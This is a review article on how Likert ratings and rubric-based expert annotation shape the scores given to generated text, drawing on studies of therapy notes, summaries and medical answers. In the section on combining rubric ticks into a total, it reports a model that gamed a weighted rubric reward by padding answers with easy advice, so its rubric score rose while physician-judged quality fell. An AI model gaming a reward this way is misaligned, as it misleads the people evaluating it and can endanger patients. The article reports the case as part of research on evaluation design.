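# Rubric-based expert annotation and Likert ratings: how the rating scheme shapes the scores given to generated text

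## Likert ratings, rubrics and what is meant by spread

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a program has written and score its quality, mostly in one of two ways. In a *Likert rating*, a person gives the whole text, or one aspect of it such as fluency, a single mark on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. With a *rubric*, a person judges the text separately on each criterion in a written list, often with a yes or no, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a score. Researchers use both to compare language models with each other and with human writers, and to check automatic scoring programs. Many believe that Likert ratings cluster on one or two points and hide differences that a rubric would reveal. "Differences" can mean differences between scores or between texts, so testing that belief requires defining some terms first.

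### One note scored twice

*TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to judge therapists' session notes, includes a note of about 250 words that the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the transcript of a counselling conversation. The client smokes, and his wife wants him to stop. According to the note, he came to therapy under pressure from her, feels that she and the children are ganging up on him, seems defensive, and is ambivalent about quitting. The plan is for him to stop gradually, perhaps with his wife present at later sessions.

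Suppose one therapist gives this note a 4 out of 5 for completeness, while another checks it against a list of 23 things a therapy note should contain and finds 14 of them. (The two scores are invented; the list is the one in the study.)

The rating of 4 shows that a therapist thought the note was good but fell short somewhere, without showing where. The total of 14 is hardly more informative by itself, but the tick sheet behind it shows which nine items are missing. Llama's note, for example, contains no direct quotation from the client, no questionnaire result and no homework, and a clinic could ask for those. However, the total counts a missing quotation as heavily as a missing reason for seeking therapy, although the therapists who wrote the list made the reason mandatory and quotations only highly recommended. A tick also shows only that an item is present in the note, not that it is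 true.

Readers also need to know what scores other notes received before they can interpret a score. Llama's notes in the study averaged 3.8 on the completeness scale and about nine ticks on the list, so a 4 would be an ordinary mark and a 14 an outstanding one, even though 4 out of 5 sounds better than 14 out of 23, which is 61%.

### What Likert added up

Likert ratings are named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who published a technique for measuring attitudes in 1932. Respondents reacted to a series of statements, usually eight or more, by choosing one of five options from strong approval to strong disapproval. Likert's scale was the sum of these answers, but his name is now also used for a single 1-to-5 rating.

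*The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) distinguishes a Likert *item* from a Likert *scale*. An item is one statement with its worded answer options, and a scale is a set of related items that yields a total. The paper reviewed 135 papers on text generation, of which 37 reported using Likert scales. Only one of the 37 used the items as a set, and the rest analysed them one by one.

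The difference between a Likert scale and a single rating item affects whether answers can reasonably be added or averaged. Amidei and colleagues argue that when one person answers a block of items with identical labels, it is at least defensible to assume that the steps between labels are equal for that person, and so to add the answers. With a single item, the researcher has to average over different people, and one person's step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be much larger than another's. Most researchers average anyway. Of the papers that used rating or Likert scales, 68 treated the points as evenly spaced numbers, and three of those gave a reason. Statisticians disagree about how much harm this does. Some find that the usual tests remain reliable on such data, while others have shown cases where the tests miss real effects or detect effects that don't exist. Any standard deviation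 of single ratings also assumes equal steps.

Adding up the answers to several questions also gives finer scores. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) point out that one seven-point question allows only seven scores. They say five such questions allow 35, though the total can take only 31 values, from 5 to 35. They also doubt that a single question can capture something as complex as fluency. In this respect, Likert's original scale, which combined several items, is more like a rubric than like the single rating now named after him.

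### What makes a rubric

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to spell out what they look for in an essay or an exam answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a rubric. Its criteria should be explicitly put into words, have a stated relation to each other, divide into independent units, and allow another evaluator to check each unit and reach the same result.

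Chen and colleagues also classify rubrics by granularity. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement. They regard it as a precursor to true rubrics, and in practice it is a Likert rating with instructions. An analytic rubric gives each dimension of quality its own graded score. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question, so the evaluator decides whether something is present, not how much of it there is. The 23-item list for therapy notes is atomic.

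The word "rubric" tends to bundle three features that can occur separately:

- **Several criteria.** The evaluator makes many small judgements in place of one large one. A researcher can do this and never combine them, as in the many papers that report fluency and grammaticality side by side.
- **Described levels.** Each point on the scale has an *anchor*, a description of what it stands for. A single Likert rating can have anchors too. When Shah and colleagues had a language model rate completeness from 1 to 5, their instructions defined a 4 as a note that "captures most of the key information from the conversation".
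- **A rule for adding up.** Likert's 1932 scale had one, with no description of the levels beyond degrees of approval.

The instructions for that language model mixed the features further, because they included the full list of criteria but still asked for one number. Anyone who compares "Likert" with "rubric" may therefore be changing one, two or all three features, and if the scores differ, they cannot tell from the comparison alone which feature was responsible.

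### Why experts, and at what price

Some texts need a specialist reader. In therapy the conversation is the treatment, and a therapist may use a technique without naming it, such as motivational interviewing, which draws out the client's own reasons for change. A lay reader could easily miss that a note on the session should mention the technique.

Rubrics take up scarce specialist time before any scoring begins. Shah and colleagues drafted theirs in three hour-long sessions with a therapist of more than 20 years' experience, and four more therapists then checked every item. Nine licensed therapists carried out 150 evaluations at $190 each, and therapists wrote 50 notes for comparison at $206 each. The total was $38,800, and the researchers stopped at 50 conversations. The rubric saves labour when therapists check what a note contains, because they need to read only the note. To check whether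 the note is true, they have to go back to the transcript sentence by sentence, which is the most expensive part of the work.

Experts are expensive, so expert panels tend to be small. In the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, evaluations by experts used one to four people, while evaluations by ordinary readers used 10 to 60. Van der Lee and colleagues prefer the larger groups, because experts bring their own opinions and predict other readers' reactions only to a limited extent. That is good advice for a text with a general audience, such as a weather report, but less helpful for a therapy note, which has no such audience. When a panel has so few experts, one unusually harsh or lenient marker can change the results considerably.

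### Spread without information

A *label distribution* is a tally of how often evaluators gave each possible score. It can cover multiple texts, multiple annotators (the people who assign the scores) or both, so it is important to check which. *Spread* is how widely the scores vary. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. A rating from 1 to 5 and a count from 0 to 23 have different units, so a fair comparison requires dividing each standard deviation by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The result is the *range-adjusted spread*. For a standard deviation of one point, it is 0.25 for the rating and 0.04 for the count. *Clustering* means that most scores fall on one or two points of the scale. A *ceiling effect* occurs when scores cluster at the top, so that good and very good texts get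 the same score.

All of these terms describe how the scores are distributed, whereas *discrimination* is the degree to which the scores separate texts that really differ in quality. To measure it, a researcher needs some knowledge of the texts that does not come from the scores.

Two further terms concern the annotators. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how far different people give the same text the same label. A common statistic for it, *Krippendorff's alpha*, compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce; it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level. Alpha can be low even when most labels match. If nearly every mark is a 5, chance alone would produce very little disagreement, and a few stray 4s are enough to use up the allowance. Alongside statistics that correct for chance, van der Lee and colleagues advise authors to report the plain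 percentage of agreement, which is easier to interpret. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from differences between texts:

reliability = variance due to texts ÷ total variance

The rest of the variance comes from the annotators and from chance.

Two hypothetical cases show how poorly spread can reflect quality. In both, a researcher knows that note A is the best of four and note D is the worst. In the first, two annotators rate the notes from 1 to 5.

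| Note | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| D (worst) | 2 | 5 |

The standard deviation of the eight ratings is 1.5, and the range-adjusted spread is 0.38, which is large because the maximum possible is 0.5. All of the spread comes from the difference between one harsh and one generous annotator, and none from differences between the notes, so reliability is zero.

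In the second case the annotators count criteria out of 23, and they agree perfectly.

| Note | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 12 | 12 |
| B | 19 | 19 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D (worst) | 17 | 17 |

The range-adjusted spread is 0.25 and reliability is 1, but the counts put three of the six pairs of notes in the right order and three in the wrong order, no better than tossing a coin would do on average. This could happen if a clinic used a rubric written for a different kind of therapy. The annotators would find the same items in the same notes, but those items would be unrelated to which note was better. If both annotators had instead rated the four notes 4, 4, 3 and 3 on the five-point scale, the range-adjusted spread would fall by half, to 0.13, but the ratings would order four pairs correctly and tie the other two.

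Shah and colleagues argue for rubrics by crediting theirs with "a broader distribution of scores, capturing nuances in note quality". A plot of the labels can show that the distribution is broader, but it cannot establish that the rubric distinguishes better notes from worse ones.

### From single marks to lists

Scoring texts one at a time was the most common way for people to evaluate generated text between 2000 and 2019. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers from that period and found 478 separate evaluations of a single quality. People scored individual texts in 207 of these, compared several texts in 72, and said whether they agreed with a statement about the text in 48. Five-point scales were the most common in the review by Amidei and colleagues, appearing in 54 of the 85 papers with rating or Likert scales. They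 were also the most common format in the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues examined. Among those papers, the ones that reported how many ratings they used to measure each quality most often used just one. The three reviews agree, but they are not fully independent because they draw on some of the same conferences.

Much of this work left the evaluators' task vague. Howcroft and colleagues found that just over half of the papers they read defined none of the qualities being measured, and that "fluency" referred to 15 different things or combinations of things. In the survey by van der Lee and colleagues, only 12.5% of the papers with human evaluation reported any agreement between annotators, mostly with values between 0.3 and 0.5. Van der Lee and colleagues recommended combining several seven-point items for each quality or having people rank the texts.

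Lists of criteria spread instead, from about 2023. Chen and colleagues describe how researchers who had relied on overall judgements and single preference scores began to write down their standards, first to evaluate models and soon to train them, with the criteria supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. By 2026 rubrics were being used in safety training and in specialist fields such as medicine, law and finance, and some systems were writing and revising their own. Over the same period, much of the scoring passed from people to *model judges*, which are language models that assess text. The popularity of rubrics in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how human experts score with them.

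## How each scheme turns judgements into scores

An annotator giving a Likert rating weighs the text's qualities to choose a score, whereas with a rubric, a formula combines the annotator's answers into a score. The distribution of scores therefore depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how annotators use the available answers. Either can widen or narrow the distribution even when the texts stay the same.

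### Steps and spread

A rubric with k yes-or-no criteria of equal value allows k + 1 totals. The 23-item list for therapy notes therefore allows 24, while a single rating from 1 to 5 allows five. Averaging ratings across annotators also gives finer scores, since three annotators who each give a mark from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different averages. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out that with few annotators and a coarse scale, some values occur often simply because few others are possible.

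Spread depends on more than the number of steps. Suppose that a note has the same chance p of meeting each criterion, and count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Let r be the correlation between any two criteria, which is high if notes that meet one tend to meet the other. A single criterion then has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of k such variances plus k(k − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of criteria, and each covariance equals r × p(1 − p). Dividing by k² turns the total into the share of criteria met:

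variance of the share = (p(1 − p) ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

With p at 0.5, the formula gives these standard deviations, in points out of 100:

| Number of criteria | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| 23 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 28 |

The standard deviation decreases down every column. Adding criteria gives the score finer steps but does not widen the spread. If the criteria are unrelated, adding more narrows the spread drastically, because the criteria a note meets by chance offset those it misses by chance. The 23 criteria produce a wide spread only when they tend to be met or missed together.

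The standard deviation of Likert ratings can easily exceed 10 points on a 100-point range. If annotators give 10% of notes a 3, 60% a 4 and 30% a 5, the standard deviation is 0.6 of a point, or 15 points when converted to that range, although most people would say that these ratings cluster. A 24-step total built from unrelated criteria varies less than these ratings do.

Easy criteria narrow the spread further. If notes meet 90% of the criteria and r is 0.3, the standard deviation drops from 29 to 17, and the rubric has its own ceiling effect. Real rubrics also mix easy and hard criteria, which the formula ignores. A criterion that every note meets adds a step to the scale but no variance.

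### What the spread consists of

If several annotators score the same texts, a researcher can split the variance of the scores into three parts:

total variance = text variance + annotator variance + residual variance

Text variance comes from differences between the texts' average scores, and annotator variance comes from some annotators scoring more harshly than others. The residual covers an annotator's particular reaction to a particular text and slips that the same person might not repeat. Only the text variance counts as distinctions the scoring has kept between texts, and even those may reflect something other than quality, such as length.

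Generalizability theory is the standard method for estimating the parts. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) contrasts the theory's separate error estimates for each source, such as raters and items, with classical test theory's single error term. Generalizability theory also provides two versions of reliability, both of which appear in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026). The relative version leaves annotator variance out of the denominator. It suits a study in which every annotator scores every text and only the order of the texts matters, since a harsh annotator lowers every text's score alike. The absolute version includes annotator variance and is the reliability defined earlier.

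Suppose that texts account for 30% of the variance in single ratings, annotators for 20% and the residual for 50%. Relative reliability is 30 ÷ 80, or 0.38, and absolute reliability is 0.30. Averaging three annotators divides the annotator and residual variance by three, which raises relative reliability to 0.64 and absolute reliability to 0.56. In this example, the averaged scores are more informative than the single ratings, although their standard deviation is smaller.

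A real split can look much worse. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three annotators rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. Each annotator rated every combination, giving 6,960 ratings in all, and their averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. When Sadab and Sakhawat divided up the variance from sentences, annotators and their interactions, 29% came from differences between annotators, 23% from annotators' reactions to particular sentences, 7% from differences between sentences and 33% from the residual. The choice of model, which the ratings were meant to assess, accounted for 0.7% of the total sum of squares, a related measure of variation. More sentences would not have made the model averages reliable, because the annotators also disagreed about which models were better. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated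 that it would take 27 annotators to reach a reliability of 0.8 for those averages. Emojis are an extreme case, with little content to judge and much room for taste, but the ratings clearly did vary widely.

When several systems respond to the same material, text variance may need splitting into the part explained by the system and the part explained by the material. SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries, covers 16 systems and 100 articles. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), crowd workers' ratings varied with the article, while the system explained no more of the variance than chance would. The crowd workers were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared. In the experts' ratings of consistency, the system explained 34% of the variance, and the article explained 5%, about as much as chance would. A researcher choosing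 between summaries of one article can therefore use the experts' variance but little of the crowd's.

The same caution applies to the rubric formula. With 23 criteria, p at 0.5 and r at 0.3, about 91% of the variance in the totals comes from whatever causes criteria to be met together. Thorough therapists might write notes that meet many criteria, or, if a different annotator scored each note, generous annotators might have marked many criteria as met. The standard deviation is 29 points in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

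### From ticks to a total

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the answers. Take an invented rubric for answering a parent whose two-month-old baby has a fever. An answer earns 10 points for telling the parent to see a doctor urgently, 5 for explaining how to take the baby's temperature, 3 for advice on feeding and 2 for a list of warning signs. It loses 8 points for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children. The table scores three answers by three rules:

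| Answer | Simple share | Weighted points | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent referral and nothing else | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| B: all the minor advice, no referral | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| C: referral, all the minor advice, and aspirin | 80% | 60% | 0% |

The simple share counts avoiding aspirin as a fifth tick. The weighted score divides the points earned, after deductions, by the 20 available. The gate gives zero to any answer that omits the referral or recommends aspirin, and uses the weighted score for the rest. The annotator's judgements are the same in all three columns, yet answer A comes last under the simple share and first under the gate.

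HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known rubric with weighted points. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and Chen and colleagues report that it required 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero, and a language model decides whether an answer meets it. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single answer can score below zero because only the average of the scores is clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

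*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to 1,100 questions in finance and law, each with 10 to 30 criteria written by professionals. For each criterion, the professionals first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level.

Deductions make spreads harder to compare, because the lowest possible score differs between questions. In the fever example it is −40%, so the range is 140 points wide, and dividing a standard deviation by 100 would exaggerate the spread. Akyürek and colleagues' variant sets the worst possible score at 0 and the best at 1, which turns answer C's 60% into 71%. It also makes the score less sensitive to wording, since a rubric's author can usually write the same requirement as a penalty for a fault or a credit for its absence.

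Weights also make the steps between possible scores finer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a benchmark of research questions whose typical rubric has 14 criteria, each worth one to three points. At the average weight, these add up to about 25 points, which gives about 26 possible totals, compared with 15 if all the criteria counted equally.

Any scheme that adds up item scores lets an answer offset a major failing with minor strengths. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion. On the 23-item list with equal weights, a therapy note that left out the client's reason for seeking therapy, an item the therapists had made mandatory, could still score 22 out of 23, or 96%.

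*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what happened when a language model had an incentive to exploit this. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions, with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to give so much easy advice that it obscured the important decision. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, word for word, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered a third of the loss. Language models did the scoring, and training exploits loopholes far more persistently than a clinician writing a note would, so the experiment shows how badly a summed score can mislead but provides little evidence of how often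 it does so in ordinary use.

On the other hand, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and judgements fixed, tried several ways of weighting and nesting them, and found no consistent improvement. The two results are probably compatible, because changing the weights in a sum still lets one criterion make up for another, whereas requiring every criterion in a group to be met does not.

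Gates prevent such trade-offs but lose detail. In a machining task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a collision check must succeed before the shape of the part earns any credit, which is sensible because a collision would wreck the machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of editing PowerPoint slides, replaced its gate with a formula that awards partial credit, because the gate had given zero to attempts that made real progress. A gate can also spread scores very widely by sending some texts to zero and leaving others near the top, while the scores no longer distinguish between the texts at zero.

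A detailed rubric can produce fewer useful values than a Likert scale. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric of 12 yes-or-no checks, applied in a fixed order, for explanations such as the reasons a person or a model gives for choosing an answer in a reading test. An explanation that doesn't state both an action and a reason is labelled "none". One that does must then meet six requirements, including grammar, coherence and conciseness. If it fails any of them, it is a bad "commentary" and the scoring ends. If it meets all six, it is at least a good commentary. If it also offers evidence, it becomes a "justification", good or bad depending on whether the evidence is plausible. A good justification that also tries to persuade becomes an "argument", good or bad depending on whether its stance is clear.

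This procedure reduces twelve yes-or-no answers to one of seven labels, although the answers can form 4,096 patterns and a simple count of them would allow 13 totals. A wordy explanation with excellent evidence gets the same label as an ungrammatical one with none, because scoring stops before the evidence is considered. The labels also do not form a clean scale of quality, since a good commentary with no evidence may well be better than a justification with implausible evidence. In practice the labels clustered, as the evaluators (two experts and GPT-4o) called most explanations justifications and few of them bad. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say they would like a more graded score, but that a valid one for explanations needs considerably more research. The answers to the individual checks keep detail that the labels lose, and from them the researchers could see that the language models' bad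 explanations failed mainly for lack of conciseness.

### How people use the scale

Annotators who agree about a text can still give it different marks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, studied 15 trained raters who had scored news summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They used the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. For each step up the scale, it relates the chance of the higher mark to the chance of the one below:

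log(chance of mark k ÷ chance of mark k − 1) = quality of text − difficulty of item − severity of rater − threshold for k

Here an "item" is one of the four aspects. The severity term measures how lenient or harsh a rater is, and each rater's thresholds show how that person divides up the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. Training and experience can make such differences small. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, puts the gap between two trained raters of the same school essays at about 1% of the score range.

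Annotators can still be lenient when they use a rubric, by ticking borderline criteria. A generous annotator gives the benefit of the doubt on all 23 criteria, so leniency averages out over more annotators but not over more criteria. Precise criteria leave less room for doubt, but even careful ones leave some. In *PRBench*, independent experts endorsed 94% of the criteria as valid. But when two experts judged whether answers met the criteria, their agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

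Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. One of the 15 raters showed it strongly. Most of the others tended to do the opposite, giving many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. This skew is common in evaluation data. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have been good or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart, and the marks alone fit both explanations. A yes-or-no criterion has no middle option, so a rubric removes central tendency from the individual answers. The totals may still bunch in the middle because, as explained earlier, unrelated ticks cancel out.

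Middle marks are also less stable than extreme ones, perhaps because few scales define what a 3 means. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems, where people rate products or films. In one study, 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval, and other work found extreme ratings more consistent than those in between. Experts scoring text may be more consistent than people rating films, but the middle marks on their scales are just as poorly defined.

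Adding points to a scale does not necessarily help. *The importance of rating scales in measuring patient-reported outcomes* compared questionnaires for eye patients. One with six answers covered the widest range, but the answers were unevenly spaced. A questionnaire with five plain, non-overlapping answers, from "never" to "always", best combined range and even spacing.

Rubrics reduce the effect of an annotator's indecision on the score, provided the criteria are clear. Hesitating between a 3 and a 4 on a five-point Likert scale moves the score by a quarter of the scale, while hesitating over one tick out of 23 moves it by about 4%. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) cites earlier research on assessment which found that vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on their overall impression. A criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" leaves an undefined middle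 ground between met and unmet, because it doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

People also differ in how they use a rating scale. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* sorted respondents to a well-being survey by how they used its four possible answers. About 46% used all the categories in the ordinary way, 19% preferred the extremes, and for the remaining 35% the second-highest category covered most of the meaningful range. These respondents were describing themselves, so the percentages may not apply to experts judging texts. If something similar happens with experts, a third of a panel could produce clustered ratings from any set of texts. A rubric removes the choice between degrees, which leaves less room for such differences, but annotators can still differ in how readily they say yes.

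### Marks depend on the other texts

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed, explains how the same text can earn different marks in different company. According to the theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* gives the formula:

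judgement = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank position

Both positions run from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, and w is the weight on range. Suppose an annotator reads five texts whose true quality, out of 100, is 20, 80, 85, 90 and 100. The text at 80 is three quarters of the way from worst to best, so its range position is 0.75. Only one of the other four texts is worse, so its rank position is 0.25. With equal weights the judgement is 0.5, or a 3 on a five-point scale. If the other four texts were at 20, 30, 40 and 100 instead, its rank position would rise to 0.75 and its score to 4.

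According to the theory, ratings also cluster more when most texts are of similar quality and annotators attend to the range, and less when they attend to rank. If the annotator in the first case went by range alone, the four good texts would all score between 4 and 5 because the single bad text would stretch the scale. Going by rank alone, the annotator would give the five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which greatly exaggerates the small gaps between the good ones.

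Experiments on the sweetness of drinks, on tips and on wages support the theory, and *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' satisfaction. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, used a simulation and two experiments to study whether people can sort items usefully after seeing only a few. If annotators settle their scales that early, the first texts in a batch could influence all later marks. None of this research involved experts judging generated text, so applying it to them is plausible but unproven.

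An annotator can judge a criterion such as "the note records the client's reason for seeking therapy" without comparing the note with others, so a rubric made of such criteria removes most of the context effect. It also removes the tendency to rank notes against each other, which spreads scores out. If every note in a batch contains the same 18 items on the rubric, every note scores 18, even if the notes differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover. An annotator rating the same batch from 1 to 5 would probably find some reason to score one note higher than another.

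### Halo effects

In a halo effect, an overall impression influences judgements that should be separate. Psychologists have known about this effect in ratings since at least 1920. Elangovan and colleagues are particularly concerned about fluent text, because people tend to believe what is easy to read. Nine of the 19 medical papers they sampled used Likert or similar rating scales to judge whether generated text was correct and complete. A well-written but false answer could score well on such a scale.

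Halo is easy to overestimate because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation between a rater's sub-scores that remains after a statistical model has allowed for real differences in ability. In a first comparison, where model judges and trained people had used different scoring schemes, the models' halo was at or above the human range. When both had used the same scheme, there was no credible evidence that the models' halo was greater.

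Splitting the judgement into criteria does not by itself remove halo, because an annotator who likes a note can score it generously on every criterion. Judging the criteria separately should help more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses model judges that see one criterion at a time for this reason, and Sunkavalli found that scoring each dimension in a separate request halved the halo in model judges. Human annotators would need to go through the whole batch once per criterion to do the same, and few budgets for experts would allow that.

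Halo also widens the spread of rubric totals because it makes scores on different criteria more correlated. If the notes alone would produce a correlation of 0.1 between criteria and halo raises it to 0.3, the standard deviation of the total for 23 criteria grows from 19 to 29 points. The extra ten points come from the annotators' general impressions. If a team makes its criteria more factual and has annotators judge them one at a time, the spread may narrow, and the team could easily mistake this improvement for a failure.

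However, general impressions are not always errors. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into separate facts to check whether it is true or complete, but add that this cannot measure coherence, which is a property of the whole text. Overall scoring may also be more consistent. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, cites earlier research in which raters found a single overall score easier to give than separate scores for each aspect of the writing, and tended to agree on it more.

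## Label distributions in existing datasets and how to draw them

Researchers have published large sets of ratings for purposes other than comparing rating schemes. Many of these ratings cluster, but so do answers to rubric criteria, and the same five-point scale can produce very different distributions. How researchers plot the ratings can also make them look more or less clustered than they are.

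### Clustered and widely spread at once

In the 2018 Alexa Prize, a contest between chatbots, the program ended each conversation by asking the Amazon customer how likely they were to talk to it again, on a scale of one to five. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, analysed 3,608 conversations about films with the winning chatbot, Gunrock. Nearly half the ratings were 5s:

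| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 386 | 404 | 566 | 664 | 1,588 |
| Share | 10.7% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 44.0% |

The range-adjusted spread of these ratings is 0.35, the same as if they were divided equally among all five points. Many of the ratings are 5s, but the 790 ratings of 1 or 2 are far enough away to keep the standard deviation high. A researcher who reports only the standard deviation could miss the cluster of 5s.

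To check users' ratings of 5, Liang and colleagues had an expert rate 50 randomly chosen conversations that users had given that score. The expert gave 27 of them a 4 or less. This is weaker evidence against the users' ratings than it looks, because 5 was the highest score, so the expert could only disagree by scoring lower, and a single expert may have been stricter than most users.

A comparison of pairs is more convincing because strictness doesn't affect it. Two researchers with experience of conversational systems read about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one that would make them more likely to come back. When the users' ratings of a pair differed by one point, the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, so the ratings predicted their choice barely better than chance. The figure fell to 38% for a gap of two points, 22% for three and 16% for four.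 A one-point gap between two users' ratings was therefore a poor guide to which conversation was better, although a four-point gap usually reflected a difference in quality.

Liang and colleagues also cite internal studies by Amazon's Alexa team, in which users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them. This is direct evidence that a five-point rating can hide differences the rater perceives, but the raters were untrained customers scoring their own enjoyment.

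### The same scale with different texts and questions

Experts' ratings can cluster even more. In *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated each of the 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. According to *ReFeR* (2024), about 1,300 summaries (roughly 81%) have a score of 5 for consistency, and about 1,100 (roughly 69%) have a 5 for fluency. *HypoEval* (2025) includes histograms of both and describes them as "highly skewed towards 5".

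Coherence ratings clustered much less than consistency ratings. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, report that the median of the three experts' coherence ratings was 5 for just over 24% of summaries. The experts, the summaries and the number of points on the scale were the same for all four qualities, so the five-point format alone cannot explain this difference. A likelier reason is that the questions differ in difficulty. A summary is consistent if the article supports everything in it, so one that stays close to the article's wording will usually pass, while coherence requires arranging the material well, which is harder.

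Some of the wider spread in coherence marks reflected disagreement among the three experts, who gave the same mark to only 12% of the summaries. The consistency ratings were useful even though they clustered at 5, because the system that wrote a summary explained 34% of their variance. The few marks below 5 must have fallen disproportionately on particular systems, so they can help a researcher compare systems.

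Scores can also reach a ceiling as the texts improve. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) hired about 200 annotators to rate 37,120 answers from one language model on five attributes, using a scale from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same scale for 21,362 answers, mostly from newer models. The table gives each attribute's average score and range-adjusted spread, which is the published standard deviation divided by 4.

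| Attribute | Average, 2023 | Spread, 2023 | Average, 2024 | Spread, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 0.24 | 2.87 | 0.32 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 0.25 | 2.96 | 0.32 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 0.19 | 3.64 | 0.16 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.17 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 0.23 | 2.00 | 0.19 |

Coherence scores moved towards the top of the scale. Marks are whole numbers with a maximum of 4, so an average of 3.64 means that at least 64% of them were 4s. Wang and colleagues conclude that coherent writing is no longer a challenge for the stronger models. This clustering near the top also lowered the correlation between coherence and helpfulness, from 0.63 to 0.50, and weakened agreement on coherence. In the newer dataset, that agreement was only 0.43 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, against 0.79 for helpfulness.

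Over the same period, helpfulness ratings became more widely spread on the same five-point scale. The more varied mixture of models may have contributed, but so may changes in the procedure. In 2023 one annotator rated each answer. In 2024 at least three did, each annotator rated two answers to the same prompt in succession, and the researchers kept only the three annotators who agreed most. They also dropped answers on which the remaining annotators were more than two points apart. In all, they and their contractor excluded about half of the annotations. The published distribution includes only the ratings left after this filtering, so it can't be used to recover the original distribution.

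### Rubric criteria cluster too

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six, and four language models wrote the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points. On one criterion, raters gave either 5 points or none for using a register suitable for the genre. Of the 72 ratings of the models' essays on this criterion, 70 were 5s. On spelling and standard usage, all 72 were the maximum of 10, which the rubric awards to any essay with errors in fewer than 1% of its words.

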